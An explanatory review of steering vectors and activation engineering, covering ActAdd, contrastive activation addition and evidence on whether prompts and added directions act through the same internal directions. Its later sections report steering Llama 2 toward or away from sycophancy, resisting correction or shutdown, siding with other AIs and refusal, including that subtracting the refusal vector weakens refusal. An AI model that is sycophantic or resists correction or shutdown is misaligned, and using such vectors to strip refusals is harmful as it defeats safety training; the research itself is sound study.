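# Steering vectors and activation engineering: the evidence that prompts and added directions select a language model's behaviour

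## Activations, directions and the claim to be tested

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a language model's internal state while it processes text, to change what it writes. This practice is called activation engineering or activation steering. It does not change the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training. Researchers have used it to change a text's topic, its sentiment, and whether a chat model refuses a request.

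A prompt can often have the same effect as a steering vector. For example, an instruction to write cheerfully and a vector for cheerfulness may produce much the same paragraph. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) classify methods of adapting a model by what they change. Fine-tuning changes the weights, prompting changes the input, and steering changes the activations. But a prompt affects the output only through the activations, so prompts and steering vectors may work through the same internal directions.

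### From text to activations

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which first look up a vector for each token, called its embedding. This vector has 768 entries in the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, and can have tens of thousands in large models.

These vectors then pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3 had 96). Each layer computes an update to every token's vector and adds it to what was there before. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the resulting running sum as the residual stream. For one token, after layer ℓ:

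h_ℓ = h_0 + (everything that layers 1 to ℓ have added)

Here h_0 is the embedding, and h_ℓ is the token's activation at layer ℓ. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's activation by a matrix to get one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores to probabilities. The model then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

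A layer has two parts, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). The MLP transforms each token's activation separately, while attention moves information between tokens. Each of several attention "heads" computes how much weight to give each earlier token, then adds a weighted mixture of information from those tokens to the current token's activation. An instruction at the top of a prompt can therefore affect the activation of a word five hundred tokens later only through attention.

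The residual stream suits outside intervention because it is a sum. A vector that an experimenter adds at layer 10 reaches layer 11 in the same way as layer 10's own output, and Elhage and colleagues point out that added information persists until a later layer deletes it. They also note that rotating the whole space and adjusting the weights to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. No single entry of the vector has a special status, so there is little reason to expect one entry to represent "politeness". A direction, which may involve all the entries at once, is a better candidate.

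### Finding, measuring and adding a direction

The commonest way to find a direction is the difference in means. The experimenter collects texts with some property and texts without it, runs the model on both sets, records the activation at one layer (often at the last token), and subtracts one average from the other:

v = (average h on texts with the property) − (average h on texts without it)

Whatever the two sets share cancels out. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) built vectors for traits such as formality and politeness from 50 contrast pairs each. A contrast pair is two texts that differ mainly in the property of interest. If the polite texts are also longer, the vector will capture some of the difference in length as well as politeness.

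Projection measures how far an activation h lies along the direction v. Dividing v by its length gives a vector u of length one. The projection of h is the dot product u·h, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. A high projection should mean that the property is present.

Steering uses the rule

h' = h + c·v

where c, the steering coefficient, sets the strength, and a negative c pushes the opposite way. The experimenter also has to choose a layer, and whether to add the vector at every token or only at some. Removal, a form of ablation, subtracts the part of the activation that lies along the direction: h' = h − (u·h)u. The projection is then zero and everything at right angles to v stays as it was. Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, give this formula in their survey of representation engineering, the practice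 of reading concepts from activations and controlling them.

### The linear representation hypothesis

This arithmetic is useful only if concepts correspond to directions, an assumption called the linear representation hypothesis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes two tests in its definition: adding or subtracting the direction changes the model's behaviour accordingly, and the projection onto it approximately measures how strongly the concept is present. In the strong version of the hypothesis, every concept meets these tests and an activation is roughly a weighted sum of concept directions, while in the weak version only some concepts meet them.

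The idea is older than today's language models. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, found that each relationship between words tends to have a constant offset. For example, the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is very close to "queen". In a larger test the same year, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, got the exact word right for 55% of semantic questions and 59% of grammatical ones with their best-known method. Their search excluded the words in the question, which raised the scores somewhat, since one of those words might otherwise have been the nearest. Researchers later found directions in image generators that added a smile to a face, and found that fixing one unit of a text network could set the sentiment of what it wrote.

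Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) brought the approach to transformers in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*. They left the weights of the smallest GPT-2 unchanged and used gradient descent, which makes repeated small corrections, to find a separate vector for each target sentence that made the model produce it. When they added these vectors at layer 6 of 12, at the first step only, the output scored 99.8 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with the target, compared with 34 at the embedding and 7 just before the output. A vector fitted to a single sentence shows that one can control a model's output from inside, but it doesn't show that a concept has a direction. Their second experiment comes closer to showing that. They averaged the vectors of 100 positive and 100 negative restaurant reviews, took the difference between the two averages, and added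 it to the vectors of new sentences. "The taste is excellent!" stayed the same at a coefficient of 1, turned into repetitions of "bitter taste" at 1.5, and became "the taste is unpleasant" at 2. A year later, in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) subtracted the activations of two prompts instead of optimising a vector.

The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis is false. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, list the counterexamples: transformers represent the days of the week as points on a circle, and one kind of recurrent network stores the positions of tokens in nested rings. Almost nothing could refute the weak version, because it covers only some concepts, and anyone who meets a counterexample can reply that the concept isn't one of them. Lee and colleagues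 therefore want every claim tied to a particular model, layer, concept and set of test data.

Their examples show how much the results depend on these choices. GloVe word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in one test and under 30% in a larger one. In a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello, linear classifiers could tell whether a disc was black or white with only 62–75% accuracy, which looked like evidence against a linear representation. When researchers tested instead whether the disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99%, which showed that the model did have a direction, but for a slightly different concept.

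A direction that reads a concept well from a model's activations need not be the one that steers it well. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that the vector one adds and the vector one reads with are different mathematical objects, even though a computer stores both as lists of the same length. Suppose one stretches the first axis of activation space tenfold and adjusts the model's weights so that its behaviour stays the same. The first entry of a steering vector must then grow tenfold to have the same effect, while the first entry of a reading vector must shrink to a tenth to give the same reading.

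### A two-number example

A model with two numbers per activation illustrates what steering can and cannot prove. Suppose the average activation is (3, 1) on texts with some behaviour and (1, 1) on texts without it. The difference in means is v = (2, 0), and the projection of any activation onto v is the activation's first number.

Suppose the rest of the model computes the log-odds of the behaviour (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the probability of its absence) as a dot product with the readout vector (1, 0). For a prompt that leads to h = (0, 2), the log-odds are 0 and the probability is 0.50. Adding v gives (2, 2), log-odds of 2, and a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 0.88. Another prompt that moves the activation to (2, −3) without steering also gives log-odds of 2 and a probability of 0.88.

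The last column of the table adds a second behaviour, which depends only on the second number, with readout (0, 1).

| Case | Activation | Log-odds | Probability of the behaviour | Probability of the second behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | (0, 2) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Original prompt, v added | (2, 2) | 2 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Original prompt, v subtracted | (−2, 2) | −2 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
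| Different prompt | (2, −3) | 2 | 0.88 | 0.05 |

The steering vector and the new prompt have the same effect on the first behaviour, but the prompt has almost abolished the second behaviour and the vector has left it unchanged. Someone who measured only the first would wrongly conclude that the vector and the prompt do the same thing, because equal outputs do not prove that the internal causes are the same.

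They also do not single out one steering vector. Adding (2, −5) to the original activation would also give 0.88, because the readout does not depend on the second number. Venkatesh and Kurapath prove more generally that if later layers are insensitive to some direction, adding any amount of that direction to a steering vector leaves the output unchanged, at least for pushes small enough that the model responds roughly in proportion. They also tested two real models of 3 and 8 billion parameters. Adding a random vector of length one, at right angles to the steering vector, made a negligible difference on average, about 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations. This experiment is weaker evidence than the proof, because a random vector of length one may be small compared with the steering vector. The experiment also compares two steered versions of the model, so two vectors that both had very little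 effect would pass as well.

### Four questions

The claim that the model represents the behaviour as a direction, and that prompts work through it, combines several claims that each need their own evidence. Lee and colleagues distinguish between a concept being readable from the activations and the model using it. Further distinctions are useful for steering and prompts.

A direction tracks a behaviour if the projection onto it rises and falls with the behaviour on texts that were not used to find the direction. A direction can pass this test even if the model does not use it. If the two averages in the example had been (3, 4) and (1, 1), the second number would also have tracked the behaviour, but the readout would still not have depended on it.

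**Does adding the direction produce the behaviour?** Because the experimenter intervenes, a positive result shows that adding a vector of this size in this direction is enough to cause the behaviour. Random vectors of the same length are a useful comparison, since any large disturbance may change what a model writes. Even a clear success does not show whether the model ordinarily produces the behaviour this way.

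**Does removing the direction stop the behaviour?** In the example, removing v from (2, −3) leaves (0, −3), and the probability falls from 0.88 to 0.50. If the behaviour stops in a real model, the model needed the direction under those conditions. If it continues, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have a second way to produce the behaviour. Barez and colleagues make this point about refusal, where a direction that steers the behaviour may be only one of several representations that affect it.

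**Do prompts act through the direction?** This is the hardest of the four questions, and the similarity between a prompt's shift and the direction is a poor guide to the answer. The second prompt in the example shifted the activation by (2, −5). That shift has a cosine similarity of only 0.37 with v (1 would mean the same direction, 0 a right angle), yet its whole effect on the first behaviour came from its component along v. A better test is to run the prompt, cancel only the part of the shift that lies along the direction, and measure how much of the prompt's effect remains.

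*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, with probability one, no prompt exactly reproduces a steered activation. Roughly, all possible prompts can be listed, whereas activations fill a continuous space, so prompts reach only isolated points in that space and a steered activation practically never lands on one. The theorem does not rule out a prompt that moves the activation a similar distance along the same direction but differs from the steered state in other respects, and such a prompt would be enough for the fourth question.

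## Adding the difference between two prompts

Activation Addition, or ActAdd, is Turner and colleagues' method of subtracting one prompt's activations from another's. LessWrong's index page *Activation Engineering* lists the first write-up under 13 May 2023. The paper followed in August 2023, and the team revised it in October 2024. The paper tested models that are small and old by today's standards, and other methods have since beaten its scores. ActAdd is still the simplest test of whether a model's activations from one text can change what it writes after another.

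### The procedure

Suppose the aim is a loving completion of "I hate you because". The experimenter takes the prompts "Love" and "Hate" and proceeds as follows.

1. Pad the shorter prompt with spaces until both have the same number of tokens. If the tokenizer splits "Hate" in two and keeps "Love" whole, "Love" gets one space.
2. Run the model on each prompt and record every token's activation at one layer, for example layer 6.
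3. Subtract the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, position by position.
4. Multiply the result by a steering coefficient, for example 5.
5. Run the model on "I hate you because" as far as layer 6, and add the scaled vectors to the activations of the first few tokens.
6. Let the remaining layers finish the computation, and generate text as usual.

Without steering, the model continued "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen", and with steering, it continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

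The model puts the same start-of-text token before every prompt, so the difference at that position is zero and the first activation that changes is the one for "I". The vector affects the words of the completion through attention, as an instruction at the top of a prompt would. Adding the vector later in the prompt steered the model more strongly, but changing the last token's activation reliably broke the syntax of the completion. Turner and colleagues suggest that a change there leaves the model no chance to integrate the addition through attention.

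The subtraction matters too. When they added "Love" alone, at layer 10 with a coefficient of 3, the completion stayed hateful, presumably because nothing had cancelled the unrelated information in that activation, such as the fact that "Love" was the first word of a text. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes a later method that averages the difference over many pairs of prompts.

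The added vectors are large. At layer 20 of GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019, the vector "Anger" minus "Calm" is about as long as the activation it is added to, and the demonstration multiplied it by ten. Each layer rescales activations to a standard length before using them, so the vector makes up roughly 90% of what later layers use at that position and, in effect, nearly replaces the token.

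The anger vector's effect on tone comes from its direction, not just its length. Random vectors as long as the unscaled anger vector made no visible difference to the completions, and random vectors ten times longer shifted the content somewhat but left the text about as coherent as before. Over dozens of prompts, the anger vector changed the next-token probabilities less than a random vector did.

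### The wedding experiments

Most measurements on GPT-2-XL use one vector, the prompt "weddings" minus a blank space. In the first experiment, Turner and colleagues added it at layer 16 of 48 with a coefficient of 1 and measured perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. They sampled 300,000 web documents, half of which contained at least one of nine words such as "bride" and "honeymoon", and split them into sentences. The more wedding words a document had, the more steering lowered the perplexity. In a follow-up comparison, the vector cut perplexity by 12.5% on wedding-related sentences without raising it on unrelated ones, where it fell by 0.6%.

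They then measured how the probabilities of individual tokens changed across about 500,000 tokens of text, to check that the gain came from words related to weddings. On average, the vector multiplied the probability of "bride" by about five, of "wedding" by almost three and of "married" by more than two. The largest decreases were smaller (about 30% for "Image"), and the tokens affected had no common theme. Two unrelated tokens, "OG" and "08", also became at least twice as likely. They conjecture that the model stores these two tokens in directions that overlap with the one for weddings.

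Given the opening "I went up to my friend and said", unsteered GPT-2-XL used a wedding word in about 2% of its completions. Adding the vector at the first layer already raised this rate, and the effect grew up to layer 6 and then declined. At the best layer, over 90% of completions contained a wedding word. This effect is very large, but the measure is easy to satisfy, because a completion that merely repeats "wedding" would count as a success. The perplexity result comes from a different layer, so the two results do not show that a single setting gives 90% success and leaves other text unharmed.

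Steering had less effect on other topics. The team generated 100 completions for each of several one-word vectors, at a coefficient of 2, and asked GPT-3.5 whether each text was on topic. Relevance rose by 5–20% on every topic except art. The wedding test used a different prompt, coefficient and judge, but its 90% result is clearly not typical.

Turner and colleagues also tried adding only the first part of the wedding vector's 1,600 entries. The number of wedding words rose fairly smoothly as they included more entries, although they had expected the method to fail because half a vector would point in an entirely different direction. If the entries are of similar size, the first half of a vector has a cosine similarity of about 0.7 with the whole, so it still points largely the same way. A gradual rise is therefore roughly what we would expect if the model represents weddings as a direction.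 For one of the six prompts, however, the first 1,120 entries produced more wedding words than all 1,600. Some entries might matter more than others, but this is one prompt with 100 completions per setting.

### Is the vector a prompt in disguise?

Turner and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that adding a vector made from a prompt is the same as inserting an extra word into the text. One is that a token is either in the text or not, so no text can add three times "wedding" minus three times a blank to the activations at the word "I".

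The researchers also experimented with the anger vector. They took the embeddings of "Anger" and "Calm", before any layer had processed them, and added the difference at layer 20. The completions were hardly angrier than usual, whereas adding the difference recorded at layer 20 itself produced a stream of insults. A difference recorded before layer 2 had an intermediate effect. They conclude that the vector's effect comes mostly from the processing between the embeddings and layer 20. But early activations are also much smaller in magnitude than later ones, so the embedding difference may have failed partly because it was too small. The researchers also judged the effects by reading only a few completions.

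The third reason is a direct comparison. They put the word "weddings" in front of each sentence and measured the unsteered model's perplexity.

| Change in perplexity | Vector added | "weddings" placed before the text |
|---|---|---|
| Wedding-related sentences | −12.5% | −11.0% |
| Unrelated sentences | −0.6% | +13.2% |

The vector and the one-word prompt improved predictions of wedding text about equally, but only the prompt made unrelated text much harder to predict. The vector is therefore not equivalent to that prompt, nor just a weaker version of it. Some other prompt could still be equivalent, and few people who wanted a model to write about weddings would prompt it with a single noun.

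The success of the transplant may matter more for understanding how prompts work. The activations that "Anger" produces still affect tone when moved into another sentence, so at least part of the word's influence can be transferred. That is good evidence that adding the direction produces the behaviour, but ActAdd does not test whether an ordinary angry prompt acts through the same direction. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reports that popular steering methods do not faithfully copy the way prompts steer.

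### Toxicity, sentiment and general knowledge

The team ran harder tests on two Meta models, OPT (6.7 billion parameters) and LLaMA-3-8B, using the "Love" minus "Hate" vector. In the toxicity test, the model continues openings that tend to draw offensive text, and an automatic classifier scores the result from 0 to 1. In the sentiment test, the model continues a film review, and the score is the share of continuations with the opposite sentiment. Disfluency is the perplexity another language model assigns to the output, so lower is better.

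Turner, Thiergart and colleagues revised *Activation Addition* (2023) again for a 2025 conference, and a co-author posted this version under the paper's original title. The team reran the tests on LLaMA-3 under uniform conditions and added a second toxicity test with text from /pol/, a politics board notorious for abuse. The disfluency figures are comparable only within one version of the paper.

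| Test | Model | Version | Score without → with vector | Disfluency without → with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | OPT | 2024 | 0.134 → 0.112 | 8.9 → 13.8 |
| Toxicity | LLaMA-3 | 2024 | 0.114 → 0.108 | 6.3 → 6.7 |
| Toxicity | LLaMA-3 | 2025 | 0.127 → 0.101 | 16.0 → 20.4 |
| Toxicity, /pol/ | LLaMA-3 | 2025 | 0.323 → 0.305 | 19.3 → 48.0 |
| Positive to negative | OPT | 2024 | 0.175 → 0.432 | 9.0 → 24.2 |
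| Negative to positive | OPT | 2024 | 0.445 → 0.564 | 9.4 → 21.0 |
| Positive to negative | LLaMA-3 | 2024 | 0.138 → 0.268 | 5.8 → 8.6 |
| Negative to positive | LLaMA-3 | 2024 | 0.417 → 0.669 | 6.1 → 15.2 |
| Positive to negative | LLaMA-3 | 2025 | 0.207 → 0.395 | 17.2 → 29.2 |
| Negative to positive | LLaMA-3 | 2025 | 0.200 → 0.349 | 18.5 → 29.3 |

The reductions in toxicity are modest, between 5% and 20%, and on /pol/ a 6% reduction came with text that was two and a half times as disfluent. The sentiment effects are larger, from 12 to 26 percentage points, but the steered text was always less fluent, often by a wide margin. Both tests are also narrow, because a vector that makes affectionate words more likely will probably improve both scores even if it changes nothing deeper in the model.

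In the 2024 version, Turner and colleagues claimed the best results to date on reducing toxicity and on turning negative reviews positive. They reported that OPT with a prompt scored 0.200 for toxicity, worse than OPT alone, and had a disfluency of 54.3. But they took these prompting results from another team's paper. That team sampled from the full range of tokens, while the ActAdd runs sampled only from the most likely tokens that together held 30% of the probability. The two teams also measured fluency with different models. Rare tokens make text less fluent and may make it more toxic, so the comparison is weak evidence about how well prompting works.

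For the 2025 revision, Turner and colleagues reran everything. The prompted model's disfluency was now about 18, almost as low as the unsteered model's, whereas the earlier table had put it in the fifties. ActAdd still changed the sentiment more often than the prompt did (39.5% against 26.5% in one direction, 34.9% against 24.6% in the other), but its disfluency was about 29. It is unclear whether a weaker vector with fluent output would still have beaten the prompt. They withdrew their claim to the best results because a method that combines the outputs of several models did better on every test. Their new toxicity table has no prompted baseline. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, a 2025 conference paper, describes changing weights or activations as often less effective than prompting.

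Another objection is that someone has to choose the layer and the coefficient. The team searched a grid of settings, usually layers 6 to 24 and coefficients 3 to 20, and tried contrast pairs until they found ones that worked. The published demonstrations show the most compelling of three completions. The team replies that good settings carry over between tasks on the same model, and the 2025 revision does use layer 6 and a coefficient of 3 for both toxicity and sentiment. However, the same settings don't suit every concept. The "love" vector worked best at layer 6, while a vector for conspiracy theories needed layer 23. The vectors for anger, for avoiding talk of injury and for placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome also failed on a different model, Llama-1-13B. Prompts need trial and error too, but revising one doesn't require access to the model's activations.

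Turner and colleagues tested whether steering damages what the model knows by having it complete 29,774 sentences from ConceptNet, a collection of everyday facts. One item reads "A salad spinner is used to remove", and the answer is "water". The wedding vector made a negligible difference to how often the right word was among the model's top guesses. This is reassuring, but only about one mild vector and one-word answers. The team did not run this test on the "Love" minus "Hate" vector, which greatly reduced fluency, and did not examine reasoning. Hao and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, that steering vectors harm overall perplexity. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* (2024) warns that many studies either use measures that understate such damage or don't measure it.

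### Can steering reach what prompts cannot?

Turner and colleagues also make a theoretical case for steering. A model trained to imitate eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians may well contain the machinery for both eloquence and mathematics. But nothing in its training data was both eloquent and mathematical, so if the model has estimated the data accurately, it will give eloquent mathematical prose a low probability, and there may be no prompt that elicits it. An experimenter might be able to switch on both kinds of machinery at once by changing the activations directly.

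The argument is weak where it infers that no prompt can elicit a behaviour absent from the training data. Training data determine what a model should predict after the kinds of text they contain, but not what it will do after a new kind of request. Asked for a proof in the style of a poet, for example, the model may generalise by combining what it learned from proofs and from poetry. The argument already relies on such generalisation, because the steered activations are also unlike any that occurred in training. If the model can produce coherent text from those activations, it is hard to see why it could not do so from an unusual prompt.

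None of the ActAdd experiments tests the argument, because they steer towards weddings, affection or milder language, all of which a prompt can elicit. A loving continuation is improbable after "I hate you because", but "I love you because" would easily produce one. The paper cites scoring better than prompting as support, but that result depends on the baselines discussed above. To test the argument, researchers could choose a combination of traits, search hard for a prompt that produces it, and then have blind judges compare the best prompted text with text steered by two vectors at once.

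There is some evidence that an added vector may not be able to convey a conditional rule, which a prompt can at least state. The team tried to install one with a vector from "Whenever I say the word goose I follow it with the special phrase AAAAHHHH" minus "I can say goose", and the model produced gibberish. However, GPT-2-XL might not have obeyed that rule in a prompt either.

Mishra and colleagues prove that no prompt exactly reproduces a steered activation, but this is not enough to support the argument, because different activations can lead to the same behaviour. Dunefsky (2025), in *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?*, offers a version of the argument that doesn't require steering to produce text that no prompt can. If a model is deceptive enough, asking it to be honest may not be enough, but steering might still force it to behave well.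 In that case the prompt fails because the model doesn't comply with it, though other prompts may be able to produce the same behaviour.

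## Adding an average difference from hundreds of prompt pairs

ActAdd builds its vector from one pair of prompts, so the vector includes any other difference between the prompts along with the intended concept. Rimsky and colleagues replaced the single pair with a dataset of several hundred pairs, a method they call contrastive activation addition (CAA). They tested it on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat, a family of Meta chat models from 2023. The paper first appeared in December 2023 and won an Outstanding Paper Award at ACL 2024, a leading conference on language processing. Its first author now publishes as Nina Panickssery.

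The final version covers seven behaviours: refusal, sycophancy (agreeing with the user at the expense of the truth), hallucination (inventing facts or accepting false premises), corrigibility (accepting correction and new goals), preferring immediate rewards, siding with other AI systems, and "survival instinct". The label "survival instinct" is misleading because a high score means the model accepts being shut down.

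### One question and two letters

Each item in the dataset is a question with two possible answers, only one of which shows the behaviour. In a corrigibility item, developers tell the model that they want to replace its core goal and ask for its verdict. Answer (A) accepts the new goal and answer (B) objects. The procedure is:

1. Run the model on the question followed by the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, here A, and record the activation at that letter at one layer. Call it h⁺.
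2. Do the same with the other letter, here B, to get h⁻.
3. Subtract h⁻ from h⁺, repeat for all n questions, and average:

v = (1/n) × sum over all questions of (h⁺ − h⁻)

To steer the model, the experimenter adds c·v to the activations at the same layer for every token after the user's prompt, including the tokens the model generates. The coefficient c is usually 1 or −1. ActAdd changed the activations for only the first few tokens.

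The vector is built from activations at a single letter, but these can contain information about what choosing that answer means, because attention gives the model access to the question and both answers. The team checked this by letting the model continue after each letter. In one item, a user who describes himself as a devout Sikh asks which of two statements the assistant agrees with. The 7B model wrote "As a Sikh, I completely agree" after the letter of the flattering answer, and respectfully pointed out that many other paths lead to fulfilment after the other letter. Alex Turner, a co-author who also led the work on ActAdd, describes the model at the answer letter as "ready to explain" its decision.

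### What averaging removes

The two texts in a pair are identical up to the letter, so the topic and wording of the question largely cancel. The letters don't. When the team plotted the activations in two dimensions, they always formed one cluster for A and another for B. A simple model shows how averaging deals with this:

difference for question i = b + s_i·a + e_i

Here b is the part that all the questions share, a is the difference between the letters A and B, and e_i is the part specific to question i. The sign s_i is +1 if A shows the behaviour and −1 if B does. If each letter shows the behaviour in half the questions, the signs average to zero and the a terms cancel. The e_i point in different directions, and if they are independent, their average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

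Suppose that e_i is three times as long as b and at right angles to it. A vector from one pair would have a cosine similarity of only 0.32 with b, even without the letter effect. Averaging over 300 pairs reduces the noise to 0.17 times the length of b and raises the similarity to 0.985. It also shortens the vector from 3.2 times the length of b to almost exactly the length of b.

*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that with more contrast pairs, the raw difference between positive and negative examples shrank, but the vectors steered better and could be used at higher coefficients.

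*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) reran CAA on the same seven behaviours and also tested whether the labels matter. Raj swapped the positive and negative answers in each pair with probability one half, then rescaled the resulting vector to the original length. In Llama 2 7B Chat, the correctly labelled vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.168 on average, compared with 0.002 for the shuffled vectors and 0.004 for random vectors of equal length. The effect therefore depends on which answer showed the behaviour, not just on the style of the questions or the vector's length.

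Averaging cannot remove anything that accompanies the behaviour in every pair, such as a warmer tone in the sycophantic answers. Turner warns that a "corrigibility vector" may not produce the kind of corrigibility the researchers intended. When the 7B model was steered with the hallucination vector, for example, many of its false answers contained stage directions such as "\*adjusts glasses\*", so the vector may partly have made the model joke or play a role.

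### Layers and multiple-choice scores

Examples with and without refusal separated suddenly at layer 10. Steering worked best slightly later, at layer 13 of 32 in the 7B model and layer 14 or 15 of 40 in the 13B model. Rimsky and colleagues suggest that the middle layers represent the behaviour most abstractly, whereas early layers are closer to the input text and late layers to the predicted words. In Raj's search, the best layers were 11 to 13 in the 7B model but 17 to 19 of 28 in Alibaba's Qwen2.5, so the best depth varies between models.

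The team built each vector from 290 to 1,000 questions and tested it on 50 others. The score is the average probability the model gives to the answer showing the behaviour. The table gives the 7B model's results at layer 13, with coefficients of −1 and 1. The last two columns are for versions of the model that the team finetuned on the same questions, either towards the behaviour or away from it.

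| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No vector | Vector added | Finetuned towards | Finetuned away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siding with other AIs | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Corrigibility | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.19 |
| Hallucination | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Immediate reward | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Accepting shutdown | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.35 |
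| Sycophancy | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Refusal | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Subtracting the vector lowered all seven scores, and adding it raised five. Some of the changes were very large. For example, the score for siding with other AIs ranged from 0.15 to 0.75. But the sycophantic answer became less likely both when the sycophancy vector was added and when it was subtracted. The scores are also averages over 50 questions, so they don't show how much the effect varies between questions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes steering as effective on average but unreliable for many behaviours.

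CAA may also weaken as models grow. Ali, Xu and colleagues applied the refusal vector to the 7B, 13B and 70B Llama 2 models and found a smaller peak effect in each larger one (*Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, 2025). They fit the curve y = 0.081 + 2.4·e^(−0.42x), where x is the number of parameters in billions. This gives about 0.21 for the 7B model, 0.09 for the 13B and 0.08 for the 70B, so nearly all of the decline is between 7B and 13B. A curve with three adjustable numbers can pass through almost any three points, so the fit is no evidence that the decline is exponential.

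Ali and colleagues also found that subtracting the refusal vector had more effect than adding it at every model size. They suggest that safety training had already pushed refusal close to its maximum, which left more room to lower it than to raise it.

### From letters to free text

The multiple-choice test uses the same format as the questions that produced the vector, so success on it could depend on something specific to answer letters. Rimsky and colleagues therefore removed the answer options and let the model write freely. In the first version of the paper, they used Anthropic's Claude 2 to judge whether each response matched the behaviour. Adding the vector increased the number of matches and subtracting it reduced them, for all six behaviours in that test and in both model sizes. The effects were larger than on multiple choice. In the final version, they used GPT-4 to rate the responses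 from 0 to 10.

The published examples use coefficients of 2 and −2. One question is whether the model would take a cupcake now or a double portion in 30 minutes. When the team added the vector for immediate reward, the model wrote that it was "just too excited" to wait. When they subtracted the vector, it wrote that it looked forward to the double portion. Another question asks for the model's favourite planet. With the refusal vector added, the model answered that it had no personal preferences. With the vector subtracted, it answered "As a space enthusiast" and chose Earth.

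A vector recorded at the letters A and B changed whole paragraphs that contained no lettered options, so the model must use some of the same representation to pick an answer and to write one. The multiple-choice scores are weaker evidence of this shared representation.

How far this extends depends on the behaviour. Raj had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, rate free text from four models on a scale from 0 to 4, without telling it which responses were steered.

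| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No vector | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Steering changed only sycophancy as intended in both directions. Raj chose steering strengths meant to lower the models' scores on knowledge tests only slightly, and stronger vectors might have had clearer effects. Even at these strengths, subtracting the hallucination vector should not have increased hallucination.

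Raj also tested whether a sycophancy vector built from questions on one subject works on another. In Llama 2 7B Chat, subtracting a vector built from questions about language-processing research lowered the probability of a sycophantic answer by 0.132 on questions of the same kind, but by only 0.008 on political ones. Across four models and both directions of transfer, 14 of 16 effects had the intended sign and 9 were statistically significant. The models seem to represent sycophancy in a way that is partly general and partly specific to the subject.

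### Vectors and system prompts together

In the comparison that bears most closely on prompts, Rimsky and colleagues combined each vector with a system prompt. For corrigibility, the positive prompt told the model that it was always willing to be corrected or changed, and the negative prompt told it never to allow this. The 13B model's multiple-choice scores were:

| System prompt | No vector | Vector added | Change |
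|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 0.83 | +0.26 |
| Positive | 0.79 | 0.93 | +0.14 |
| Negative | 0.53 | 0.59 | +0.06 |

The vector alone did slightly better than the positive prompt alone. The two together did better than either, so the vector evidently still has an effect when the model is already given the prompt.

Two results elsewhere are exceptions. Adding the sycophancy vector lowered the 13B model's score from 0.63 to 0.60, and adding the refusal vector under a positive prompt lowered it from 0.95 to 0.92. On 50 questions, a change of 0.03 equals one and a half answers, and a score of 0.95 has little room to rise, so the refusal result may mean nothing. The sycophancy result is harder to dismiss because the 7B model's score also fell, from 0.69 to 0.62.

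The prompt and the vector may push the activation along the same direction, or they may reach the same answer by separate routes. The corrigibility results fit both explanations equally well, because the team measured only the output. The last row of the table fits poorly with the simplest version of the shared-direction account, in which the two effects add in log-odds. Under the negative prompt, the same vector raised the score by only 0.06, much less than one would expect from that account, even though the score had plenty of room to rise. Perhaps later layers still attend to the instruction after the vector has been added, and partly undo the vector's effect.

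The comparison with prompting also depends on the prompts. The first version of the paper used in-context examples of sycophantic or non-sycophantic answers. Sycophantic examples did almost nothing to the 7B model, and the vector reduced sycophancy more than the examples did. Commenters on Turner's post *Steering Llama 2 with contrastive activation additions* (2024) pointed out that the non-sycophantic examples seemed to make the 13B model more sycophantic, which suggested that the prompts were poor. One author agreed that they "were not optimized for reducing or increasing sycophancy". The same author regretted using one system prompt throughout, which told the model to be honest even when the examples were sycophantic.

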